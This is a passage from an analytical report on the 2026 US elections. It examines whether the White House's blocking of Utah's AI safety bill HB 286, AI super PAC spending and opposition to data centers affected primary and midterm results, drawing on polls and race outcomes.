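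That suspicion may have helped Fiefia, who ran as an outsider and attacked the industry's money. But Stratos itself did not give him an advantage over McCay in District 18, because McCay's position was, if anything, more hostile. McCay told KSL that he doubted taxpayers should offer incentives for a data center "in a desert". Fiefia supported data centers that were "a true net benefit for people" and wanted a more open process for approving them.

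Stratos is more useful as a comparison. Supporters of data centers, including Adams, argued that the country needed them for national security and to compete with China, which was also the White House's case against HB 286. That argument did not protect Adams from voters who were worried about water and electricity. Stratos would understandably matter more to voters than the memo did, because it was a specific local project that would use the state's water, and the controversy broke out shortly before they voted. By June the memo was four months old, and most voters had probably never read the bill it stopped.

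Lee's defeat had little to do with AI. KSL and other outlets had reported allegations, which he disputed, that he tried to use his office to benefit a former employer in return for money, and Stevenson was a popular former mayor of Layton. But the race offers a rough comparison for Fiefia's margin. Stevenson won about 65% against Lee, a Republican incumbent, in a race that involved no dispute with the White House over AI, and Fiefia's 69.5% is not so much higher that AI is needed to explain it.

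Experts disagreed about whether there was a general wave against incumbents. Murray saw one and thought it explained why so many incumbents had drawn strong challengers. Morgan told KSL that McCay and Lee had simply faced good opponents. The victories of Moore and Maloy are evidence against a very broad wave, though they do not rule out anger at the state legislature in particular.

### Evidence for and against a backlash

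Fiefia defied the White House on AI and still won the Republican primary in Utah by a large margin. Legislators elsewhere have dropped or weakened bills for fear of angering the administration, and this result should reassure those who feared punishment from their own voters. It is less reassuring for legislators whom Trump might personally oppose, since he left Fiefia alone, and for those in states where Republicans are less independent of Trump than in Utah.

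There is much less reason to believe that people voted for Fiefia because of HB 286. No pollster appears to have published a survey of the district's voters, so nobody knows how many had heard of the memo, what they thought of it, or whether it affected their votes. Some may have backed Fiefia because of his work on AI, but others may have liked his energy or disliked the flag.

Fiefia's results at the convention and in the primary are weak evidence that the memo did not turn many Republicans toward him. He won nearly 59% of the vote among convention delegates and 69.5% in the primary. Delegates follow state politics closely and were more likely than ordinary voters to know about his fight with the White House, so if the memo had helped him much, one might expect him to have done better among delegates. The comparison is imperfect because delegates differ from other Republicans in many ways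 and Fiefia had two more months to campaign before the primary.

Turnout in the District 18 primary also showed no sign of great excitement. The race drew 10,126 votes, compared with 17,913 in the District 7 primary, which Adams lost. Utah's Senate districts have similar populations, although some have more registered Republicans than others. A contest between two sitting legislators, one of whom had spent months in a public dispute with the White House, should have attracted more interest than usual.

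The dispute brought Fiefia attention. AP sent a reporter to the Riverton meeting, which would have been unlikely if HB 286 had died quietly in committee. National coverage probably made a first-term representative look more important, and the quarrel gave him an easy way to show his independence. But without evidence that this attention brought him many votes or much money, the primary is better evidence that the White House could not easily punish Fiefia than that voters punished the White House.

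### The general election and Fiefia's next bill

Fiefia then beat the Democrat A. Dane Anderson in November. Two days after the election, he led the preliminary count by about 55% to 45%, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. Utah Republicans generally had a bad election. KSL's *Top Utah Senate leader, other lawmakers trail challengers* reported that a Democrat was leading the race for Fiefia's old House seat on election night. Fiefia therefore appears to have done better than his party in at least part of his area.

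Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader who had objected to HB 286 from the start, lost his seat to the Democrat Shana Anderson. AI does not seem to have been the reason. In KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*, he blamed national politics, while Anderson said she was concerned about his support for a bill on unions and a school voucher program. His defeat could still help Fiefia. Cullimore had been the frontrunner to replace Adams as Senate president, and with Cullimore, Adams and McCay gone, the new Senate will lack three of the Republicans who had resisted the bill or echoed the White House's objections to state AI laws.

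Fiefia said at a conference in Washington on 1 December that he would bring the legislation back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The proposal he described would keep HB 286's main requirements on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to require independent audits, which would go further than HB 286 did. They have not decided how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, or how to require audits without expanding government.

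Fiefia also suggested that states keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This would concede part of the position he had defended in February, since half of HB 286 deals with those risks.

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing their own rules on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The act would spare state rules that protect minors, so Fiefia's child protection plan might survive even if much of the rest did not. He objected that the limits on states would last three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

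## AI super PAC spending and what it bought

Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs, which spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One network wanted Congress to override state AI laws, as the White House did, and a rival network wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI. Their wins and losses do not reliably show which side of the Utah dispute voters preferred, because most AI-funded advertisements did not discuss AI and the networks largely stayed out of close races in November.

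### Donors and aims

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025, promising to "support candidates aligned with the pro-AI agenda" (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It has one committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

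Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. In July, Tech Influence Watch, a political spending tracker by the writer Molly White, put the total for the group's three super PACs at $75.8 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money for an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI.

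Former members of Congress Chris Stewart (R-Utah) and Brad Carson (D-Oklahoma) announced the rival network, Public First, in November 2025. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that attacked David Sacks over the White House memo. Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values PAC. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

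*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that by August the AI company Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million. The Deseret News described Anthropic's first $20 million as a donation to elect lawmakers, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. The restricted money may still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on them.

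OpenAI itself does not donate to political committees, although reporters often described the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. Both networks support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted. They disagree mainly about state regulation. A spokesman for Leading the Future told Jenkins that Congress should set AI policy because it is hard to combine protection with innovation "on a state-by-state basis". Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". On HB 286, Leading the Future's aims were therefore close to the White House's, while Public First's were close to Fiefia's.

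Meta concentrated on state elections. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and it and Google created a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. State legislators decide bills like HB 286, so this money was in some ways more relevant to Utah than the money in congressional races. But most of the AI money in state races went to eight other states, according to Jenkins.

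### What the Utah dispute changed

These networks predate the dispute over HB 286. When the White House sent its memo, Leading the Future was six months old and Public First was three months old. Leading the Future had already chosen New York legislator Alex Bores as its first target. Anthropic announced its first $20 million in February, the same month as the memo, but it said it acted because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposed to more regulation, WYSU (2026) reported.

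The memo also does not explain Public First Action's best stretch of fundraising. The group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, starting just before Bores's primary. Its organizers credited a backlash against super PACs that had attacked pro-regulation candidates.

The Utah dispute may have influenced where some of the money went. The Deseret News reported that Stewart was "disappointed" by the White House's move against the bill. A few months later, his committee spent heavily on a Utah Republican who had been involved in the aftermath.

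### Two congressional primaries in Utah

That Republican was Representative Celeste Maloy, who had been a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House after the administration stopped HB 286. Defending Our Values, which Stewart runs, first spent about $880,000 on ads for her in the Republican primary for the 3rd Congressional District. By mid-June, the total was just under $1 million, the seventh-largest sum AI super PACs had spent on any race in the country.

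Stewart had another reason to help Maloy, who had been chief legal counsel in his congressional office. He said his committee had interviewed her about AI like any other candidate.

Her opponent, the former state legislator Phil Lyman, criticized her over the money. He complained that she had not mentioned the committee when she told a debate audience that she should be making decisions about AI. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he said. Lyman wanted the government to leave AI development alone because he feared that officials would use the technology for surveillance.

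At a debate in St. George on 16 June, Maloy said she had "worked hard" against proposals to prohibit nearly all state restrictions on AI. "The feds aren't as nimble as the states are", she said. The Deseret News (2026) attributed the proposals to Sacks. The timing was awkward because four days earlier, Anthropic had suspended its newest models after the Trump administration barred foreigners from using them, so Maloy's largest outside supporter depended on a company in open conflict with the president. An obscure committee, Keeping America Strong, had also just spent $300,000 against her, and its website featured an AI-generated fake video of her.

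Maloy won by 67,135 votes to 35,034. Republican voters therefore did not punish her for resisting the White House on state AI laws, and neither did Trump, who had endorsed her. But she was also the incumbent, she had raised ten times as much as Lyman over the previous two months, and Lyman had embraced false claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, as an AP report carried by CFJC Today noted.

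The effect of the ads is also hard to see in the results. Maloy's share of the primary vote was about 15 points higher than her share of party delegates in April, when she beat Lyman by 50.95% to 49.04%. But Representative Blake Moore, who does not seem to have had comparable help from AI groups, improved even more. He won 33.7% of delegates, according to KSL's *Moore, Maloy head to GOP primary after state convention*, and 56.7% of primary voters. Utah's delegates were much less friendly to incumbents in Congress than its primary voters were.

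In the Democratic primary for the 1st District, the industry's network supported Ben McAdams, a former congressman with a moderate record. Think Big reserved $450,000 of television time for him in June, and its spending soon passed $1 million. The Deseret News reported that only two candidates in the country had by then benefited from more AI money. McAdams's main rival, state senator Nate Blouin, had signed the June letter against preemption and called for a moratorium on new AI infrastructure. Blouin portrayed the race as an attempt by billionaires to buy a seat. McAdams had disclosed owning stock in a large data center under construction in Delta, Utah.

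Another candidate, Michael Farrell, thought Blouin was making too much of the difference between corporate and other political committees. Blouin had accepted just over $43,000 from political committees, though none from corporate ones, while McAdams had taken more than $142,000. Farrell told The Daily Utah Chronicle (2026) that it was "a little silly and naive" to treat money as cleaner because it came from a committee that a corporation had not formed.

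McAdams won about 52% of the vote in the unofficial count. The political adviser Frank Pignanelli attributed part of the victory to Republicans and independents, because about 6,700 people from outside the party had requested Democratic mail ballots in the district (Cabrera (2026), in *One of Utah’s hottest Democratic races*). Even if all of them voted for McAdams, he had about 22,800 other votes, far more than Blouin's roughly 15,500 but fewer than the 27,000 for his three opponents combined. A united progressive campaign might have made the race close. McAdams was also better known, and his campaign had raised $2 million, about three times as much as Blouin's.

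Both nominees were strong favorites for November. Kamala Harris would have carried the 1st District by 24 points in 2024, according to Ballotpedia, and the Daily Herald's *Utah Republican Primary* (2026) called Maloy the heavy favorite in her district. The two networks spent about $2 million, and each helped someone likely to vote on preemption in the next Congress. They spent in different parties' primaries, so they did not test their positions against each other in Utah.

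### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks did oppose each other directly in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future targeted him in November 2025, when he was far from the front of a crowded field (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

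It eventually spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sataua puts Public First's spending on his behalf at about $15 million, while Jenkins, citing Tech Influence Watch, gives $13 million for its Democratic arm and nearly $19 million for three AI-focused committees together. One of the smaller contributors was Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic operatives formed in June to oppose Leading the Future. Other outside money brought spending past $40 million, making the contest the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

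Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman with a similar position on AI. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and mentioned protecting children, jobs and the environment (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

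The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode supports AI regulation and had helped pay for the January poll in Utah, so Calvin had an incentive to see a backlash. Super PACs supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and their ads could account for much of his rise. In March, the two super PAC networks each gave Transformer a poll of the race, and the results differed so much that the effect of the ads was unclear. Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, and was expected to win.

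Both networks had aims beyond winning one seat. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that a new member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg that politicians who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry would learn that Leading the Future might target them, and that Public First's supporters would learn that they could count on its help.

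Michael Toscano had explained the Utah memo in much the same way. The memo helped stop a bill and cost far less than the $8 million Leading the Future spent on its campaign against Bores. Bores lost, but the congressional nominee who defeated him had sponsored the same law. The super PAC's spokespeople said little about Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of that kind, according to a news article that Encode AI reposted.

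By July, Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Tech Influence Watch, so it had not used its money to punish Republicans who disagreed with the White House either. That month, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI safeguards. Republicans in Congress who resisted preemption could therefore hope for Public First Action's help and had little reason to fear Leading the Future. This slightly weakened the White House's hold on them, but it resulted from the wider fight over AI regulation, which began well before the memo.

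### Races for state office

In Florida, both networks supported the same candidate for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman and the frontrunner. Public First ran ads praising him for apparently opposing federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy Leading the Future supports. Donalds had also signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. Leading the Future may have disagreed with him about state laws but wanted a friendly relationship with the likely next governor.

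In Kansas, Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor in August. It also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, including Utah. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, said in April that states "play a critical role in getting this right". His statement is hard to reconcile with the group's spokesman's argument for leaving AI policy to Congress, but a group that wants fewer state laws has reason to seek allies in state government.

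### Why the ads rarely mentioned AI

Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad calling the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Gober won the nomination. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the ad did not explicitly mention AI, and came closest when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, has collected more than 175 ads from AI-funded committees, and its researchers say that most of them do not discuss AI either.

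AI was a poor issue to campaign on. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other but still ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. An ad in favor of light regulation would have bored many voters and annoyed others. Leading the Future needed only the candidates to know why it was spending money.

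Public First's ads for Donalds were among the exceptions. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes an ad that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, bought in Kansas. The ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would try to regulate it for their own benefit. The group was supporting Republican senator Roger Marshall, who lost his seat.

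Opponents of the spending were more willing to talk about AI. Fiefia, Blouin, Lyman and Lasher all made the industry's spending an issue. Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, set up a website to track Leading the Future's donations. It linked the donations to child safety, saying that chatbots had been accused of "flirting with children" while billionaires paid to stop safeguards (Common Dreams). Some Democrats were more cautious. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins) quotes advice that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing." If politicians followed that advice, the spending influenced them in a way that election results would not show.

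No ad about HB 286 or the White House memo appears in coverage of these races. Public First could have run one. It had tens of millions of dollars, a founder from Utah and an obvious example of the White House rejecting a plan to protect children. But it apparently preferred to help Republicans who agreed with it, and ads attacking a Republican White House could have made that harder.

### Safe seats and close races in November

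AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure in some headlines included $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

The two main AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, but were much less active afterward. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and its network still had $34 million available. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

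Sledge says the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become and retreated from races where their support might do harm. This fits Leading the Future's reported decision not to repeat the campaign against Bores. But safe seats are attractive anyway, because a small contribution can win the gratitude of someone almost certain to be in Congress.

Safe seats also make a super PAC's record look better than it is. Leading the Future had won 25 of its 28 primaries by July, according to the article on Rep. Lieu's website. White shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the largest crypto network. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

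The table lists the results of close November races in which Sataua and White reported spending by Leading the Future, Public First or their affiliates. Some of that spending came during the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future, $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Defending Our Values, $274,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
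| Florida 25th District | Defending Our Values, $857,000 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Think Big, $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Montana 1st District | American Mission, $590,000 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
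| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

Five of the six Republicans lost, and both Democrats won. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans whom either side had supported also lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted these results much better than which network supported them. In Florida's 25th District, the only race in the table where the two networks were on opposite sides, the industry's Democrat beat the Republican supported by the pro-safeguards network, which had spent over three times as much. Neither that result nor the one in Colorado, where Public First's side won, is good evidence of whether voters wanted more or less AI regulation.

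The industry spent more on South Carolina's general election than on any other competitive one. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, supported Graham through her primary runoff and the general election. Sataua puts their combined spending at $4.8 million, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," beat her 51.1% to 46.7%.

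The nickname shows that AI money can give an opponent something to attack, but it is less clear that Graham lost the seat because of the money. Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto spending but no AI money. Andrews's attack was about data centers, which many voters disliked for reasons that had little to do with chatbots or state safety laws.

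Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its own success, since two of the three Republicans it had helped in the races above also lost. The claim is better supported as a judgment of what its rival's money achieved. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

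Earlier in the year, after several primary victories, Leading the Future told Fox News that it would spend $1.5 million on three more Republican candidates, all in districts that Fox described as reliably Republican. One of them, Flint, had Trump's endorsement but conceded in November. After Bores was defeated, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto had said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The industry's super PAC still wanted Congress to write those guardrails, rather than states like Utah.

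## Whether concern about AI decided votes in November

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. AI was a much bigger issue than in the 2024 campaign, but most of the anger about it concerned data centers and their effect on electricity bills. Few votes seem to have depended on what chatbots do to children or whether states may regulate AI, the two issues in the Utah dispute.

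### Why a popular position may move few votes

Even a very popular position changes few votes if its salience, the weight people give it when they vote, is low. In a hypothetical election, 1,000 voters would split evenly between a Republican and a Democrat if chatbots were not an issue. In each party, 80% want rules to protect children from chatbots, and the Republican candidate opposes such rules. Of the 800 who want the rules, 400 already support the Democrat. If 2% of the other 400 care enough to switch, the Democrat gains eight votes and wins by 508 to 492. If only a quarter of those 400 know where the Republican stands, the gain falls to two votes.

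A less popular position can move more votes. Suppose only 40% of the same voters blame the Republican for high power bills, again evenly across the parties, but a tenth of the 200 who could switch do so. The Democrat gains 20 votes and wins by 520 to 480.

The White House memo was more like the first case. Few voters had probably heard of it, and those who disliked it had no obvious candidate to vote against. Trump was not on the ballot, and Fiefia, one of the Republicans who was, had sponsored the bill.

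### Where voters ranked AI

Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September, up from 7% in December. More named the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (44%), and healthcare (38%). Respondents could evidently choose more than one issue.

AI ranked lower when people had to choose one issue. In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, dated 29 October, in which 3% called data centers the most important issue in their vote, placing them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in the result, but the NBC poll, which OpenAI did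 not fund, produced the same figure. Earlier rankings by other firms had also put AI near the bottom.

The largest survey was the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, so at most about three in ten chose any other issue.

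Rankings can understate an issue that feeds into a bigger one. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, argued that many people who named the cost of living as a concern were partly angry about data centers, which they blamed for their electricity bills. That argument is reasonable for data centers, but it doesn't support the claim that child safety moved votes, because a parent worried about chatbots would have had no reason to call that worry inflation.

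### What voters told exit pollsters

Exit polls made AI look much more important. In NBC's, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Lundry reports that about a quarter of voters in the AP poll called AI data centers crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC and CBS have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so their results may not be independent.

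AI can be a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters and the most important issue for only 3%, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. Far more of NBC's respondents rated government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) or immigration enforcement (73%) as crucial or major than rated AI that way.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. TrueDot divided its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. In that half, 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. The gap was 24 points, and chance would rarely produce one of more than about four between groups of that size. Evidently, more people say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes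 that it did.

Even the 33% includes many people whose vote did not change, such as lifelong Democrats who say data centers influenced their vote for a Democrat. CBS News found that most opponents of local data centers backed Democrats, but the 62% of Republicans who opposed having one nearby still predominantly voted Republican. The poll could not count Republicans who stayed home, so it may miss some votes the party lost over the issue.

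A better test would present two otherwise identical candidates, randomly vary one candidate's position on AI rules for children, and compare the support each version of that candidate gets. TrueDot varied the question instead, so its experiment measured how people explain their votes rather than what would change them.

None of the AI results that Lundry reports from the three Election Day surveys measures concern about children separately. NBC asked about AI and data centers together, so some of the 56% in its survey may have been thinking of chatbots, but there is no way to tell how many.

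### Power bills, jobs and children

Data centers are less popular than AI. In the September survey, 51% of Americans viewed AI unfavorably and 42% favorably, while 58% viewed data centers unfavorably. Half of 2024 Trump voters liked AI, and a majority of all Americans used it at least once a week, Boudreau reports. Opposition to a data center in one's own community rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. Gallup had found even more opposition in May. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed.

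The main reason was money. In September, 44% worried that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility costs, and 38% that they would use up scarce water. TrueDot's respondents put higher electricity bills first (23%), ahead of harms from AI (15%). The item about harms is the closest on either list to child safety, and it presumably covers everything from lost jobs to rogue systems.

Concern about jobs is harder to separate from other issues. Some people fear that AI will replace workers, while others complain that a data center employs few people once it is built. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* lists a lack of jobs among candidates' complaints about data centers. The 44% who made jobs and the economy a priority in September may have had neither concern in mind.

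Concern about children is popular in both parties, so it gives voters little reason to switch. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Someone angry about a data center could therefore see a difference between the parties' records, but a parent who wanted rules for chatbots had less reason to think that electing a Democrat would help, even after the White House fought HB 286.

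### What the local ballot measures asked

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the figure that spread most widely after the election. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also reported 41 measures and one exception, while Reason counted two exceptions. Lundry, who built a website to track the measures, counted 47, of which the side that wanted restrictions won 46.

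In most places, voters approved a limit on future data centers, so they did not literally reject 40 proposals. Only 13 of the 47 measures would have allowed or welcomed a data center, and voters rejected all 13. The table gives Lundry's breakdown.

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions on whether people wanted data centers | 10 | 81% |
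| Specific projects | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rules that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

All of these concerned buildings and land, so a person's vote on them doesn't show whether they support HB 286. Someone could want a data center in town and still support the bill.

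The measures are also a poor sample of the country. About 260,000 people in ten states voted on them, and 21 of the 47 measures were in Ohio. Some reached the ballot because opponents had already organized. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to challenge the rezoning of about 546 acres, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn it even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

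Opposition to data centers was strongest when the question was specific. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a measure that required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects but did not mention data centers. In New Jersey, Stockton University found voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

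HB 286 had none of these advantages for its supporters. It would have required companies based mostly in other states to publish documents, and nobody in Utah could vote on it directly. A law about safety plans is closer to the procedural rule that Harwood rejected than to a nearby construction site. However, rejecting a rule on industrial projects doesn't mean people would reject one on chatbots.

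### Races in which data centers may have mattered

Chow (2026) wrote in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers "helped shape key races". The best example is Ohio, where Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned AI companies in a memo that Democrats were exploiting the issue (Washington Examiner, *Republicans start to turn on data centers as midterm elections approach*). In the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown, but so did those who rated the economy badly. These were probably largely the same people, so the poll cannot separate the two motives.

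In Texas, Democrats Gina Hinojosa and James Talarico won the governorship and a Senate seat. Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could restrict them, and Talarico wanted to end a state tax exemption for them that may cost $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centers. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) also points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

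Newsweek offers a more systematic comparison. Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted by the day after the election, 13 scored as AI boosters. To show that support for AI hurt them, the magazine would also need to report how many boosters won. If most House Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, most of the losers would be too, whatever their voters thought of AI. Its Senate figure is even less reliable, because it describes two of five defeated incumbents as 60%. That percentage is correct only if Darline Graham of South Carolina is included as a third, but Newsweek counted her separately because AI money had supported her.

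NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that campaigns and other groups spent $311 million on ads mentioning AI data centers in 137 races, with Democrats accounting for $234 million of it. Yet Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis posted on X that Reason cited. They may have used the ads in harder races. Reason suggested that Democrats struggled to stand out because Republicans had also turned against data centers. A pre-election NPR analysis carried by MPR News (2026) found that the two parties were making largely the same argument.

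None of these contests was mainly about child safety or blocking state AI laws. The closest to a test of state regulation was the June primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores lost to a candidate who had sponsored the same AI safety law.

### Prices, the war and the president

Republicans had good reason to expect losses even without concern about AI. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. Garofalo (2026), who works for an advocacy group, gives data centers a large role in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, but starts with that pattern, high prices for groceries, housing and healthcare, and the effect of the war in Iran on gas prices.

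Trump was another burden on his party. Most voters in the AP poll seemed "exhausted and exasperated" by him, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). NBC's respondents were most concerned about the economy and heavily preferred Democrats on that and almost every other issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). Candidates had chosen their subjects accordingly. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) examined a sample of 1,300 online ads. Among those that argued a case, the economy and the cost of living came up in 41%, more than any other issue.

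This also weakens the evidence from a Hart Research survey that Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, publicized in November. Voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, after neither party had an advantage in August. By 56% to 20%, they said that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. The large shift suggests that the White House's closeness to the industry had become a liability. But voters who were turning against Republicans over prices may have come to prefer Democrats on nearly every issue, including data centers.

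Garofalo points out that few people predicted the size of the Democratic victory, which included Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa and at least five governorships taken from Republicans. Data centers could be part of why the win was larger than expected. But Democrats gained House seats "basically everywhere", he says, and a national swing fits national causes such as prices and the president better than disputes over particular building sites.

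If a third of the 3% who called data centers their most important issue switched from Republicans to Democrats because of them, one voter in 100 would have changed sides, moving the margin by two points. That could decide a very close race, but it is less than half of Brown's lead in Ohio. This estimate is rough, and the true effect may have been larger near big projects or among people who ranked data centers second or third, and smaller if most of the 3% were already Democrats.

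There is no similar starting figure for children's safety or state AI laws. These issues probably had a much smaller effect, since no power bill or local construction site reminded voters of them. The memo itself probably changed almost no votes.

### Whether Utah was different

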